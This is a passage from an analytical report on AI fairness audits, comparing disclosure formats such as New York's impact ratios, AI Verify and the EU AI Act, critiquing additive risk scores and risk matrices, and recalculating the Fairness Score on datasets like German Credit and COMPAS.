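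Auditors may also pool data from several employers, even if they hire for different jobs. Suppose one employer has 100 male and 20 female applicants and interviews half of each group, while another has 20 male and 100 female applicants and interviews a tenth of each. Each employer selects men and women at the same rate, but the pooled selection rates are 43% for men and 17% for women, a ratio of 0.38. Pooling can also hide a real gap.

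An auditor could avoid the problem by calculating a ratio for each employer and averaging the ratios. This method may be sound, but readers could not reproduce the averages from pooled rates and would have to trust them. HireVue (2023), a report on the company's hiring assessments, states that its combined impact ratios "cannot be computed directly from the aggregated selection rates" in its tables.

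### Europe's technical documentation

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to write much fuller reports, from December 2027 for most listed uses. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page, which predates the July 2026 amendment, lists what the reports must contain. Providers must describe the system's purpose, design choices and training data, explain why its performance metrics are appropriate, and include test logs and signed, dated test reports. They must also report the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts and the system's accuracy for specific groups.

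Reviewers can check the grade without a score by comparing the stated purpose with the Act's list of high-risk uses. The public cannot, because the documentation goes to authorities and, for some systems, to an outside assessor. Mittelstadt (2024) points out in *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, a guide for national equality bodies, that these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to have a system tested if the documents they obtain are insufficient. For example, an equality body that finds no error rates for older women could ask for a test that measures those rates.

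Mittelstadt mainly objects that providers set their own expected accuracy for each group. He imagines a skin cancer tool that works well on light skin and badly on dark skin. If the provider documents a low expected accuracy for dark skin, the tool still performs as expected. An equality body should instead ask whether someone could build a tool that works well for both.

A company's size can also change the report. The amendment extended simplified documentation to companies with fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in turnover, according to *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus* (2026), a guide from the trade association ACT. A small lender's credit model can harm a rejected applicant as much as a large bank's, so the shorter form reflects the cost to the company more than the risk to the public.

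### The formats field by field

| Field | Canada | Nishpaksh | AI Verify sample | New York | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk grade | Impact level | Risk category and score | None | None | High risk, by type of use |
| Answers behind the grade | Yes | Yes | Process answers, without points | None | Description of purpose |
| Number of people in each group | Not required | Not specified | No | Yes | Not specified |
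| Error rates by group | Not required | Yes | Yes | No | Accuracy by group |
| Combinations of groups | Whether the department assessed them | Not specified | Only if the company selects several attributes | Sex combined with race | Not specified |
| Limit on acceptable gaps | None | User sets it | None | None | Provider sets it |
| Who can read it | Public | Organisation decides | Organisation decides | Public | Authorities and some outside assessors |

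Neither of the two report formats that are always public requires error rates. A rejected applicant can look up a Canadian system's grade or a New York tool's selection rates, but may never learn how often either one wrongly rejects people like them.

### The same hiring tool in two reports

Suppose an employer uses a tool to choose which of 1,000 applicants to interview. For simplicity, all the applicants are Black or white. The New York table would look like this:

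| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 500 | 170 | 34% | 0.85 |
| White | 600 | 240 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black | 400 | 130 | 32.5% | 0.81 |
| White men | 300 | 120 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 120 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 200 | 50 | 25% | 0.63 |

Women as a whole and Black applicants as a whole are both above four-fifths, but Black women are far below it. The table doesn't show why. The employer might reply that fewer Black women in this pool were qualified, and a reader couldn't check that claim.

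Now suppose that recruiters review all the applications by hand and judge 400 people qualified, exactly 40% of each of the four combined groups. The employer uses these judgements to produce an AI Verify report, selecting gender as the attribute and the false discovery rate as the metric. Some of the entries might be:

| Part of the AI Verify report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Share of interviewed people who were unqualified | Men 0.20, women 0.20, gap 0.00 |
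| Share of rejected people who were qualified | Men 0.13, women 0.19, gap 0.06 |
| Most influential inputs | Years of experience, gaps in employment |
| Process for monitoring fairness after launch | No |

This report has useful information that the New York table lacks. Gaps in employment are a plausible reason for the difference between men and women, and a reviewer can see that nobody is monitoring the tool. But the report omits race, and an employer could easily describe differences of 0.00 and 0.06 as negligible.

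The employer would learn much more from the recruiters' judgements by choosing different attributes and a different metric. The tool selected 40 of the 80 qualified Black women (50%) for interview, compared with 80% of the qualified people in every other combination of race and gender. AI Verify can show this gap if the employer selects gender and race together and compares true positive rates. New York's table doesn't show it because the table has no column for qualifications.

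### Who stands behind the figures

The word "audited" covers very different amounts of work, though readers may give a report more weight because of it. Brajovic and colleagues define an audit as testing whether a product, service or process meets certain requirements, which a company can do for itself. They define a certification as a third party's assurance that those requirements are met.

In a self-declaration, the organisation vouches for its own system. If the employer using the hiring tool fills in the AI Verify report alone, no one else questions its choice of gender as the only attribute. In a completeness check, a reviewer confirms that the organisation has filled in every field and has the documents it claims to have. The same report could pass this check because AI Verify doesn't require a second attribute. An independent auditor who repeats the measurements needs access to the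 applicants' data or the tool. The auditor could recalculate the 0.06, then add race and find the gap for Black women.

*Ontological Specification for Ethical Algorithmic Bias*, from the engineering association IEEE, describes a certification scheme that falls between a completeness check and a full audit. Assessors score evidence from 1 to 5, and 3 is usually a pass. The evidence is mostly documents, including test results, plans for intervening when bias appears, and records of how well past interventions worked. Assessors can judge whether the plans are good as well as whether they exist, but the specification does not generally require them to rerun the tests.

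The scheme also uses the risk grade to decide which requirements apply. An initial risk profile rates the system as low, medium or high impact. Low-impact systems face the fewest requirements and high-impact systems face all of them, while elements with particularly strong risks may need a score above 3. However, the scheme sets no general limit on the gap between groups, so a higher grade may bring more paperwork without a more demanding measurement.

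New York requires an auditor who doesn't work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor, and who had no part in building, distributing or using the tool. But the auditor can calculate the ratios from records that the employer or vendor supplies, without running the tool. If the vendor leaves out a region where women did badly, correctly calculated ratios can still mislead. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, allows such limits on the data, although the audit should explain them. The city doesn't approve auditors or define a statistically significant audit. It also forbids auditors to infer missing demographic data, which prevents wrong guesses but can leave many applicants out of the table.

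A commenter in New York City's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* complained that the law defined the impact ratio but not an adequate audit. The final rule partly addresses this by specifying the calculations, the data and the auditor's independence, but it has no procedure for verifying the records. A bad result has no automatic consequence under Local Law 144, so the employer may keep using the tool, subject to the ordinary laws against discrimination.

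### A shared vocabulary for findings

The formats also use different words for similar things, which makes it hard to compare reports or search many of them at once. Some projects give each item a fixed code that software can read. *General description of the AI system*, a page from the AI Cards project, splits the AI Act's documentation into small numbered items. Item R2b-1-7, for example, covers trade-offs the provider made to comply. A regulator could use the codes to find every report that lacks that item, but not to judge whether a trade-off was reasonable.

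*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, July 2026) offers a vocabulary for audit findings. It has 70 specific risks in 10 categories, and 32 of the risks are public. Auditors can label their findings with the public risks, each of which has a definition and a permanent web address. The taxonomy also links risks to 18 laws, standards and other frameworks, so one finding about unequal outcomes can go into reports for several regulators.

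Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that different kinds of unfairness need different audits. In their view, auditors should measure unequal outcomes with statistics and demographic data, study stereotyping and demeaning portrayals by reading the system's output closely and consulting the people it portrays, and monitor over time for bias that builds up through feedback. The argument is convincing for the hiring tool, because a table of interview rates can show the gap for Black women but would miss rejection letters that praised men's leadership and women's friendliness. If the tool learned from recruiters' choices, someone would also have to compare results from different years. New York's annual audits could support that comparison, but employers only have to publish the latest one, so outsiders would need to save the old tables.

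The taxonomy comes with a method for grading test results from A to E. The worst result largely determines the grade, so good results elsewhere cannot hide it. In a privacy example, an older language model, GPT-4-0314, received an E after disclosing personal data in 0%, 51% and 84% of trials as the prompts increasingly encouraged it to. For the hiring tool, the same approach would base the grade mainly on Black women's ratio of 0.63 instead of averaging it with the other groups' ratios of 1.00.

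But Galdon Clavell and colleagues work for Eticas, an audit firm that does not publish most of the thresholds it uses to turn results into grades. If Eticas gave the hiring tool a D for unequal outcomes, a reader could look up what the risk meant but could not work out why a result of 0.63 earned a D rather than a C. Another auditor could use the same risk label with different thresholds and give the tool a B.

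## What measurement theory says about scores, cut-offs and test size

Eticas bases the grade largely on the worst test result, whereas Canada's questionnaire and the fictitious bank's both add up points. The two methods can therefore grade the same application very differently.

### Adding up ranks

An answer such as "minor", "moderate" or "severe" is a rank. It shows order but not the size of the gaps between answers, whereas a temperature scale has equal steps, so differences between temperatures are meaningful. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) points out that addition has no defined meaning for ranks. Assessors add them anyway, because adding 3 and 2 looks more sensible than adding "high risk" to "moderate impact".

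Suppose a questionnaire has five questions about how a wrong decision could affect someone's money, health, legal rights, housing and free time. Each answer runs from 0 (no effect) to 4 (severe and permanent). A total of 0 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 10 is medium and 11 to 20 is high. Another method uses only the worst answer, so 0 or 1 is low, 2 or 3 is medium and 4 is high. A letting agency uses one tool to schedule minor repairs, and a hospital uses another to choose patients for cancer scans.

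| | Repair scheduling | Cancer scans |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 1 | 0 |
| Health | 1 | 4 |
| Legal rights | 1 | 0 |
| Housing | 1 | 0 |
| Free time | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **5** | **4** |
| **Grade by total** | **Medium** | **Low** |
| **Grade by worst answer** | **Low** | **High** |

When the answers are added up, five nuisances scored 1 each outweigh a missed cancer scored 4, because the step from 3 to 4 counts the same as the step from 0 to 1. The designer could just as well have numbered the answers 0, 1, 3, 10 and 30, which keeps them in the same order. The scan tool would then lead by 30 points to 5. Renumbering can't change which tool has the worst answer, since that depends only on order, but grading by the worst answer still assumes that a 4 for health is as bad as a 4 for money.

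Adding points across questions is reasonable if each point multiplies the risk by the same factor. If an extra point means ten times as many people affected on one question and ten times as much harm per person on another, adding the points is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. But it is hard to see how a question about whether staff can explain a model would fit such a scale.

The worst-answer rule would give an application with five answers of 3 the same grade as one with a single 3. It also becomes more likely to grade harmless applications too high as a questionnaire grows. If assessors wrongly choose the gravest answer to each question 10% of the time, independently of their other answers, a harmless application has an 88% chance of at least one such error in 20 questions. A sensible compromise is to let a few questions about severe harm set a minimum grade and use the total score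 only to raise it.

### Risk matrices and their defenders

Most of the research on this problem concerns risk matrices, which are tables that turn a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. They can put very different risks in the same category or rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper gives an example based on an American military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. The first gets the lower risk rating because each leak is tiny.

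Reversals are most common when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Cox found that a matrix can then do worse than random choice. Suppose a matrix rates a risk as low if frequency and severity are both under 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, and medium if one of them is over. A model that harms 40% of people with a severity of 35 causes an average of 14 units of harm per person. Another model harms 15% of people with a severity of 60, for an average of 9. The matrix rates the first model low and the second medium.

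That is a mistake if average harm is the right measure, but a regulator might reasonably care more about the smaller group with the worse injuries. In that case, the scheme should openly give priority to severity, so that the order doesn't depend on where someone happened to draw the boundaries.

Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, defends matrices as a way to start a useful discussion, keep a workshop on track and bring some consistency to priorities. In another essay, Talbot accepts most of the critics' findings but objects that they study the matrix in isolation from the inputs people use with it. This is a fair objection to relying on the mathematics alone, but it would be stronger with evidence that users correct the errors. Cox noted that there was little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions. Cox also argued that different users may give the same risk opposite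 ratings, in which case the inputs add further errors.

### Near the boundary

Cut-offs also create an incentive to understate answers. The incentive is strongest just above each cut-off, where a small change is enough to lower the grade and is easiest to defend as a matter of judgement. If the bank's loan model scored 13, the project manager could avoid the full high-risk test by lowering one answer by a point, whereas at 17 the same change would not affect which test the bank had to run.

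Krisper describes a similar boundary in car safety, where engineers add ranks for severity, exposure and controllability to get a safety class from A to D. Lowering one borderline rank can move a component from D to C, which halves the development effort. One exposure rank covers situations that most drivers meet "a few times a year" and the next covers those an average driver meets at least once a month, so a situation that arises six times a year could arguably go in either. Engineers can also choose to measure exposure by frequency or duration, and switching can change the rank entirely.

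Honest mistakes matter near a boundary too. Suppose that 20% of the bank's ten answers are off by one point. The table gives the chance that a truly high-risk application ends up as medium, first if the errors are equally likely in either direction and then if they all lower the score. (For simplicity, it ignores the fact that an answer of 2 can't go any higher.)

| True score (13 or more is high) | Errors in both directions | All errors downwards |
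|---|---|---|
| 13 | 35% | 89% |
| 14 | 14% | 62% |
| 15 | 4% | 32% |
| 16 | 0.7% | 12% |

Random errors partly cancel, so they rarely change the grade of an application that scores three points from a cut-off, but errors in the same direction add up. A longer questionnaire makes random errors less important, because with four times as many questions the typical random error only doubles while the range of scores quadruples. It doesn't help against a manager who skews every fifth answer in the same direction, because that error also quadruples.

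One remedy is to have a second person assess every application within two or three points of a cut-off. Another is to make the requirements rise gradually with the score. If the bank required 100 test cases per group for every point, a score of 13 would require 1,300 cases per group, and understating one answer by a point would reduce that by only 100. This works for the amount of data but not for all-or-nothing duties, such as hiring an outside tester.

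### Why people keep using simple scores

A points score takes little effort to produce, and the same answers always give the same grade. *Evolving AI Risk Management*, by Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024), describes a scored questionnaire of 60 statements about how well a company manages AI risk. Many practitioners wanted something coarser, so the designers grouped the statements into nine topics that a company can score instead. The statements describe actions an outsider could verify, such as evaluating and documenting bias, rather than making claims like "our AI systems are fair". Dotan and colleagues say that scoring models like this one are useful partly because they are simple, but acknowledge criticism that they oversimplify and lack evidence.

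Simple scores can also be checked, unlike an expert's overall impression. Anyone with Canada's point table can see that severe harm alone doesn't lead to a high level. Britain's scoring scheme for non-native species had already been peer reviewed when Hughes reported further problems with its mathematics in *Notes on the mathematical basis of the UK Non-Native Organism Risk Assessment*.

Krisper would replace ranks with estimated quantities, each with a range of uncertainty, and simulate the total risk. This avoids adding ranks, but somebody still has to supply the estimates. For a new loan model, a probability distribution for the harm from wrongful refusals might still be a guess, even though it looks more rigorous than a rank.

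Psychologists who assess the risk of violence have also had to choose between judgement and fixed rules. *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment* (2020) places their methods on a range from unstructured judgement to fully rule-based scoring, and lists finding empirically valid risk factors as the first component of an assessment. The case for rules applies to AI questionnaires only if someone checks whether the answers predict later harm. Until then, a score is good enough to separate a song recommender from a loan model, but it is a weak basis for distinguishing an application with 12 points from one with 13.

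### Fairness metrics that cannot all hold

Even a correct grade doesn't determine which fairness metric the tester should use. The best-known dispute over this choice concerns COMPAS, software that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. The developer replied that the high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups, a property called predictive parity.

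Both were right, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how. In the records she used, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. These shares are the groups' base rates. Now imagine a tool that catches 60% of reoffenders in each group and whose high-risk labels are correct 60% of the time in each group:

| Per 1,000 defendants | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
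| Reoffend | 510 | 390 |
| Correctly labelled high risk | 306 | 234 |
| All high-risk labels | 510 | 390 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 204 | 156 |
| Do not reoffend | 490 | 610 |
| **False positive rate** | **42%** | **26%** |

The last row follows from the others, so a programmer can't fix it without breaking one of the two equalities above. Chouldechova's general formula is:

False positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × t

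Here p is the base rate, v is the share of high-risk labels that are correct, and t is the true positive rate. If two groups have the same v and t but different p, their false positive rates must differ, unless every high-risk label is correct or t is zero.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. Such a tool cannot both be accurate within each group and give people with the same true outcome the same average score in both groups. The exceptions are again equal base rates and perfect prediction. Suppose that, in both groups, people who reoffend score 0.7 on average and the rest score 0.3. If the scores are accurate, a group's average score must equal its base rate p, so p = 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which gives p = 0.5. A group with any other base rate must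 have either inaccurate scores or different averages.

### When a grade tightens the limit but leaves the metric open

Suppose a high grade lowers the largest gap allowed from 10 percentage points to 2, but the bank chooses the metric. The original loan model is 15 points from statistical parity and about 1 point from predictive parity. If the bank chooses predictive parity, the model passes under either limit, so the grade doesn't affect the result.

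Requiring every metric creates the opposite problem. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, derived a limit on how useful a model can be if both its selection rates and its error rates must be close to equal. For a yes-or-no decision, they measure usefulness by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate:

Usefulness ≤ (gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates) / gap in base rates

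In the loan example, 60% of group A and 50% of group B would repay, so the base rates are 10 points apart. The original model has a usefulness of 0.75 for group A and 0.70 for group B. If each gap may be up to 5 points, the formula gives a maximum usefulness of 1, which rules out no model. If each gap may be up to 2 points, the maximum is 0.40. To stay within 2 points, the bank would need a much worse model, such as one that approves 68% of good borrowers and 28% of bad ones in group A, and 70% and 30% in group B.

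Allowing moderate differences between groups makes it easier to meet several fairness criteria at once than the impossibility results suggest. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and precision in which each measure differs between groups by no more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, they found many such combinations when base rates were less than 20 points apart. They then searched real data for sets of people that a fair model could select. They found sets ranging from 5% to 90% of pupils for a Ukrainian mathematics exam, where rural and urban pupils' base rates differed by 12 points, but none for a German exam with a gap of 18 points.

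Bell and colleagues' search used the pupils' actual results, which a model would have to predict, so it shows that a fair selection exists but not that a developer could build a model to find it. They also showed that base rates differ at least as much between combined groups, such as Black women and white men, as between the broader groups, which leaves fewer options. If a high grade both tightens the limit and adds combined groups, each change makes the test harder to pass.

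Adding more metrics doesn't provide certainty that a model is fair. Smola and Smola proved that if two groups' data differ, a model can satisfy any finite list of fairness criteria and still violate another. They recommend choosing criteria to suit the setting, such as equal error rates in criminal justice or equal selection rates in hiring. A grading scheme could require a specific metric for each type of use and set the limit on that metric according to the grade.

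### How many people a test needs

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of people a bias test needs. For two groups of equal size and a comparison of selection rates, it becomes:

People per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two selection rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of models with no gap, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a real gap of this size.

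| Selection rates | Impact ratio | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 0.80 | 385 |
| 50% and 45% | 0.90 | about 1,560 |
| 50% and 48% | 0.96 | about 9,800 |
| 10% and 8% | 0.80 | about 3,200 |

The first and last rows have the same impact ratio, but the last needs more than eight times as many people because the gap is only 2 points. A rule that sets one ratio and one sample size for every employer would therefore work much better for a warehouse that hires half its applicants than for a law firm that hires a tenth.

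*Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) proposes measuring bias by the sample size needed to detect it, so a model counts as less biased if its gap takes more people to detect. By that measure, the law firm is far less biased than the warehouse, but a gap that is hard to detect can still harm rejected applicants.

Metrics based on errors usually need more data, because they are calculated from only some of the people tested. Singh and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether Americans have a high income. They needed 855 people in total to detect its 9-point gap in selection rates between Black and white people, but 1,379 to detect an 11-point gap in true positive rates, which cover only people who do have a high income. Allowing a tolerance also raises the number needed. Showing that a 10-point gap exceeds a 5-point limit takes about 1,540 people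 per group, four times the 385 needed to show that it exceeds zero.

The formula above suits an outside auditor trying to prove that a model is unfair. If the sample is too small, the auditor will probably find no unfairness, and a careless reader may take that as proof that the model is fair. Singh and colleagues suggest that internal audits might reverse the burden of proof, so that the developer has to show that the gap is below the limit. A small sample then makes the developer's case harder to prove. Doing this for high-risk systems would give their developers a reason to collect more data.

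### Small groups and combinations

If two groups' true selection rates are 50% and 40%, a test with 100 people per group detects the gap about 30% of the time, and a test with 50 per group about 17% of the time. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates when a group is too small for a test to detect any bias. If a model rejects 90% of people overall, the smallest group in which a test could detect bias against its members has 35 people, all of them rejected. In a smaller group, chance could too easily explain the result even if everyone was rejected.

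Fixed limits don't account for group size. Ferrara and colleagues, citing Agarwal and colleagues, applied the ±10-point band to 20 random splits of the COMPAS data. For one small group, the gap fell outside the band, indicating bias, in roughly half the splits. In a separate dataset on incomes, the gap for a large group stayed within the band, although it was too consistent to be chance. Their own method calculates a range of plausible gaps for each group and reports bias only if the range excludes zero. This prevents false alarms about small groups, but serious discrimination against a few people can go unreported.

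Some researchers instead multiply each gap by the group's share of the population. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) points out that this relaxes the limit most for the smallest groups. A 40-point gap for a group that makes up 1% of applicants would count as 0.4 points and pass almost any limit.

Testing many combinations also produces more false alarms. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and three age bands make 30 combinations. If a tester checks each one separately at the 5% level, a perfectly fair model has about a 79% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. A standard correction lowers that chance to 5% but roughly doubles the number of people needed in each combination.

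The gap between the highest and lowest groups also tends to grow with the number of groups, even when there is no real difference between them. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a study of whether AI agents discriminate, reports that in this case the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups is about 2.25 times the typical difference between two groups. Its first version compared these two quantities and wrongly presented the result as evidence of disparity. New York's impact ratio uses the most selected group as its reference, so it will also tend to look worse as the number of groups rises.

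Even a large dataset can include too few people from small groups. A tester who can choose whom to include needs 11,550 people to have 385 in each of the 30 combinations. If the tester samples applicants at random and the rarest combination makes up 1% of them, the total rises to about 38,500. For applications with a high grade, requiring testers to seek out members of small groups could therefore help those groups more than requiring a larger sample overall.

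## Tests of the combined fairness score on datasets

Small groups are also a problem in the experiments behind India's Fairness Score, but the bigger problem is how the score combines its metrics. Agarwal and colleagues (2022) tested the score on three public datasets. UCI Adult contains American census records from 1994, and the model predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. German Credit contains 1,000 loans, which the model sorts into good and bad risks. The third dataset comes from a health insurer that wanted to know which customers might also buy vehicle insurance.

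They also made four "balanced" versions by adding synthetic records and deleting others at random until two groups had equal shares of favourable outcomes. For each of the seven versions, they trained a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) on a random 85% of the records and tested it on the rest. They calculated the statistical parity difference and impact ratio from the training data, and the other three metrics from the model's decisions.

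| Dataset version | Bias Index: race | Bias Index: sex | Bias Index: marital status | Fairness Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, original | 0.186 | 0.311 | 0.495 | 0.646 |
| Adult, balanced by sex | 0.200 | 0.045 | 0.472 | 0.703 |
| Adult, balanced by race | 0.049 | 0.304 | 0.521 | 0.651 |
| Adult, balanced by marital status | 0.165 | 0.069 | 0.063 | 0.891 |
| German Credit, original | – | 0.104 | – | 0.896 |
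| German Credit, balanced by sex | – | 0.086 | – | 0.914 |
| Health insurance, original | – | 0.112 | – | 0.888 |

Only the balanced German version passes the 0.9 mark.

### Real and apparent gains in the Adult data

The score is most useful when gaps are large. In the original Adult data, the true positive rates of married and unmarried people differ by 41 percentage points, and the score of 0.646 is a clear warning. Balancing by marital status almost eliminates that gap. It also cuts the index for sex from 0.311 to 0.069, presumably because sex and marital status are correlated in these data. A score based only on the model's decisions would also have risen, from 0.794 to 0.932, so the gain is not just an artefact of the training data.

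But the paper's description suggests that Agarwal and colleagues balanced each version before splitting it. If so, the test records were balanced too, and the model might do worse on the real population.

For race, however, all three gaps in the model's decisions widened, and the false positive gap rose from 4.4 to 9.2 points. The index for race still fell, from 0.186 to 0.165, because the impact ratio in the training data improved from 0.60 to 0.67. Agarwal and colleagues observed that balancing one attribute tends to reduce bias in the others. That happened in four of the six cases, but balancing by sex raised the index for race, and balancing by race raised the index for marital status.

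### The German credit score, step by step

In this table, a negative difference means a lower rate for women than for men.

| Metric | Original | Distance squared | Balanced by sex | Distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference (data) | −0.085 | 0.0073 | 0 | 0 |
| Impact ratio (data) | 0.882 | 0.0140 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal opportunity difference | −0.068 | 0.0046 | +0.089 | 0.0079 |
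| False positive gap | −0.133 | 0.0178 | −0.167 | 0.0279 |
| Average odds difference | −0.101 | 0.0101 | −0.039 | 0.0015 |
| **Mean of the squares** | | **0.0108** | | **0.0075** |
| **Bias Index** | | **0.104** | | **0.086** |
| **Fairness Score** | | **0.896** | | **0.914** |

Balancing sets the first two metrics to their ideal values, regardless of the model's decisions. These metrics contributed 40% of the total squared distance before balancing and none after. If the score had covered only the model's decisions, balancing would have lowered it from 0.896 to 0.888.

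Both error gaps between men and women grew. The balanced model approves a larger share of good borrowers among women and a larger share of bad borrowers among men, so it sorts women more accurately. The two gaps now have opposite signs, so they partly cancel in the average odds difference, which shrinks from 0.101 to 0.039. Averaging the sizes of the gaps instead would give the balanced version a score of 0.898, just short of a pass.

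Differences this small could easily be chance. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) reports that the dataset includes 310 women, of whom 109 defaulted, and 690 men, of whom 191 defaulted. A random 15% of the original records would contain about 16 women and 29 men who defaulted. Approving one more of those 16 women would change the false positive gap by 6 points, and the margin of error on the gap is roughly 30 points either way.

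The original version may also have failed because of how the data happened to be split into training and test sets. In the whole dataset, 65% of women and 72% of men are good risks, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90, compared with 0.88 in the training data. If the first two metrics were calculated from the whole dataset and the other three kept their test results, the original version would score 0.901 and pass.

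The thesis *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) suggests that a stable answer would take many runs. Its error estimates for German Credit still varied widely after 1,001,000 random forests, although on average they indicated equality between groups. German Credit also stores sex and marital status in a single variable, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes coding errors that still affect studies that extract sex from it, so some people in the "female" group may not belong there.

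### One ratio decides the insurance case

For the insurance data, four of the five metrics are within 3.5 points of their ideal values. The fifth, an impact ratio of 0.752, accounts for 98% of the squared distance from the ideal. Without it, the score would be 0.981 instead of 0.888. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the dataset had no significant bias by sex, even though it did not meet their pass mark.

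The ratio is low because the outcome is rare. The published figures imply that about 10% of women and 14% of men were interested in vehicle insurance. Agarwal and colleagues treated interest as the favourable outcome, but wanting a policy is not clearly better than not wanting one. If they had counted the uninterested customers instead, the rates would have been 90% and 86%, giving a ratio of 1.04 and a score of 0.976.

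The same choice arises in lending. A bank that approves 96% of men and 92% of women has an impact ratio of 0.96, yet it refuses women twice as often as men.

### A higher score with wider error gaps

Researchers who want to use the Fairness Score mostly have to calculate it themselves, since, as *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) points out, the available open-source fairness tools did not include it. Arthur, Yussif and colleagues (2026), in *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naïve Bayes*, did so for a simple classifier that they had modified to reduce bias. Their main change was to give each group its own cut-off, so that both groups had the same selection rate. These are their results for sex in the Adult data:

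| Metric | Standard model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the true positive gap | 0.032 | 0.217 |
| Size of the false positive gap | 0.008 | 0.148 |
| Statistical parity difference | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| Impact ratio | 1.717 | 1.000 |
| Fairness Score | 0.776 | 0.909 |

The modified model passes although both error gaps are well outside the ±10% band. Equal selection rates improve the score twice, because the statistical parity difference and the impact ratio are calculated from the same two rates. On COMPAS, both error gaps also widened while the score rose from 0.556 to 0.812. But on a heart disease dataset, both gaps narrowed and the score rose from 0.919 to 0.979, so a higher score can also reflect a real improvement.

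The paper's formula is a root mean square, but the printed scores match a plain average of the four distances. The root mean square would give the modified model 0.869, a fail. Arthur and colleagues also compare their score of 0.909 with 0.736 for Agarwal and colleagues' model. But the Bias Index for sex in Agarwal and colleagues' 2022 paper is 0.311, which corresponds to a score of 0.689. That index also includes two metrics calculated from the training data, while Arthur and colleagues calculated the same two from their model's decisions. The two papers' results therefore aren't comparable, even though they use the same dataset and the same name for the score.

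Trading one gap for another is common, and Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, proved why. They studied models whose predicted probabilities are right on average across the whole population. For a yes-or-no outcome, two kinds of unfairness must add up to a fixed total: differences in what a given score means for each group, and differences in the scores of people with the same outcome. The identity is:

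Total unfairness = mean squared error × difference in a group's share between the two outcomes

In the loan example, group B makes up 45% of the people who would repay and 56% of those who would default, a difference of 0.10. If approvals and refusals are converted into probabilities of repayment, the model's mean squared error is 0.116, so the total is about 0.012. Any model with the same error on these applicants has the same total, so the bank can redistribute it but would need a more accurate model to reduce it.

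In Elzayn and Goldin's experiments on COMPAS, bias-reduction methods from two open-source toolkits tended to reduce one kind of unfairness and increase another. They also tended to make the model less accurate, which raised the total. But the total is a net figure, so large gaps in opposite directions can cancel out, as they do in the average odds difference. It also leaves out statistical parity, so a developer can improve the Fairness Score by equalising selection rates without reducing the total.

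### Nishpaksh on COMPAS

Prakash and colleagues used three logistic regression models in their COMPAS test. They constrained one, the "fair" baseline, to give groups equal selection rates. The other two had no such constraint. One used race, and the other used attributes related to sex.

The baseline's gaps are nevertheless wider than the race model's, which matters because the software measures bias by distance from the baseline. The five published metrics are enough to calculate the missing Fairness Scores, treating each model as a system with one protected attribute:

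| Model | Score by distance from the ideal | Score by distance from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| "Fair" baseline | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| Race model | 0.818 | 0.804 |
| Sex model | 0.586 | 0.239 |

The baseline has a perfect score by definition under the software's formula. The race model is the fairest of the three when measured against the ideal, but it would still fail at 0.9.

These calculations use the equalised odds figures as printed, including their errors. If the baseline's figures concern sex, the baseline might treat racial groups equally, and the race model might not be fairer. Still, Prakash and colleagues describe the baseline as close to parity, although its figures imply selection rates of about 44% and 25%.

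The labels may also be reversed. The dataset codes reoffending as 1, but the metric definitions treat a prediction of 1 as the favourable outcome. Unless the software swapped the codes, it counted a prediction of reoffending as favourable. That error would reverse the direction of the differences without changing their size, but it would change the size of the ratio, as in the insurance case.

The version history lists only the original paper by Prakash and colleagues, dated January 23, 2026. The software's page at IIIT-Delhi, which develops it, refers readers to the same paper and gives no further test results.

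### Other formulas, samples and groups

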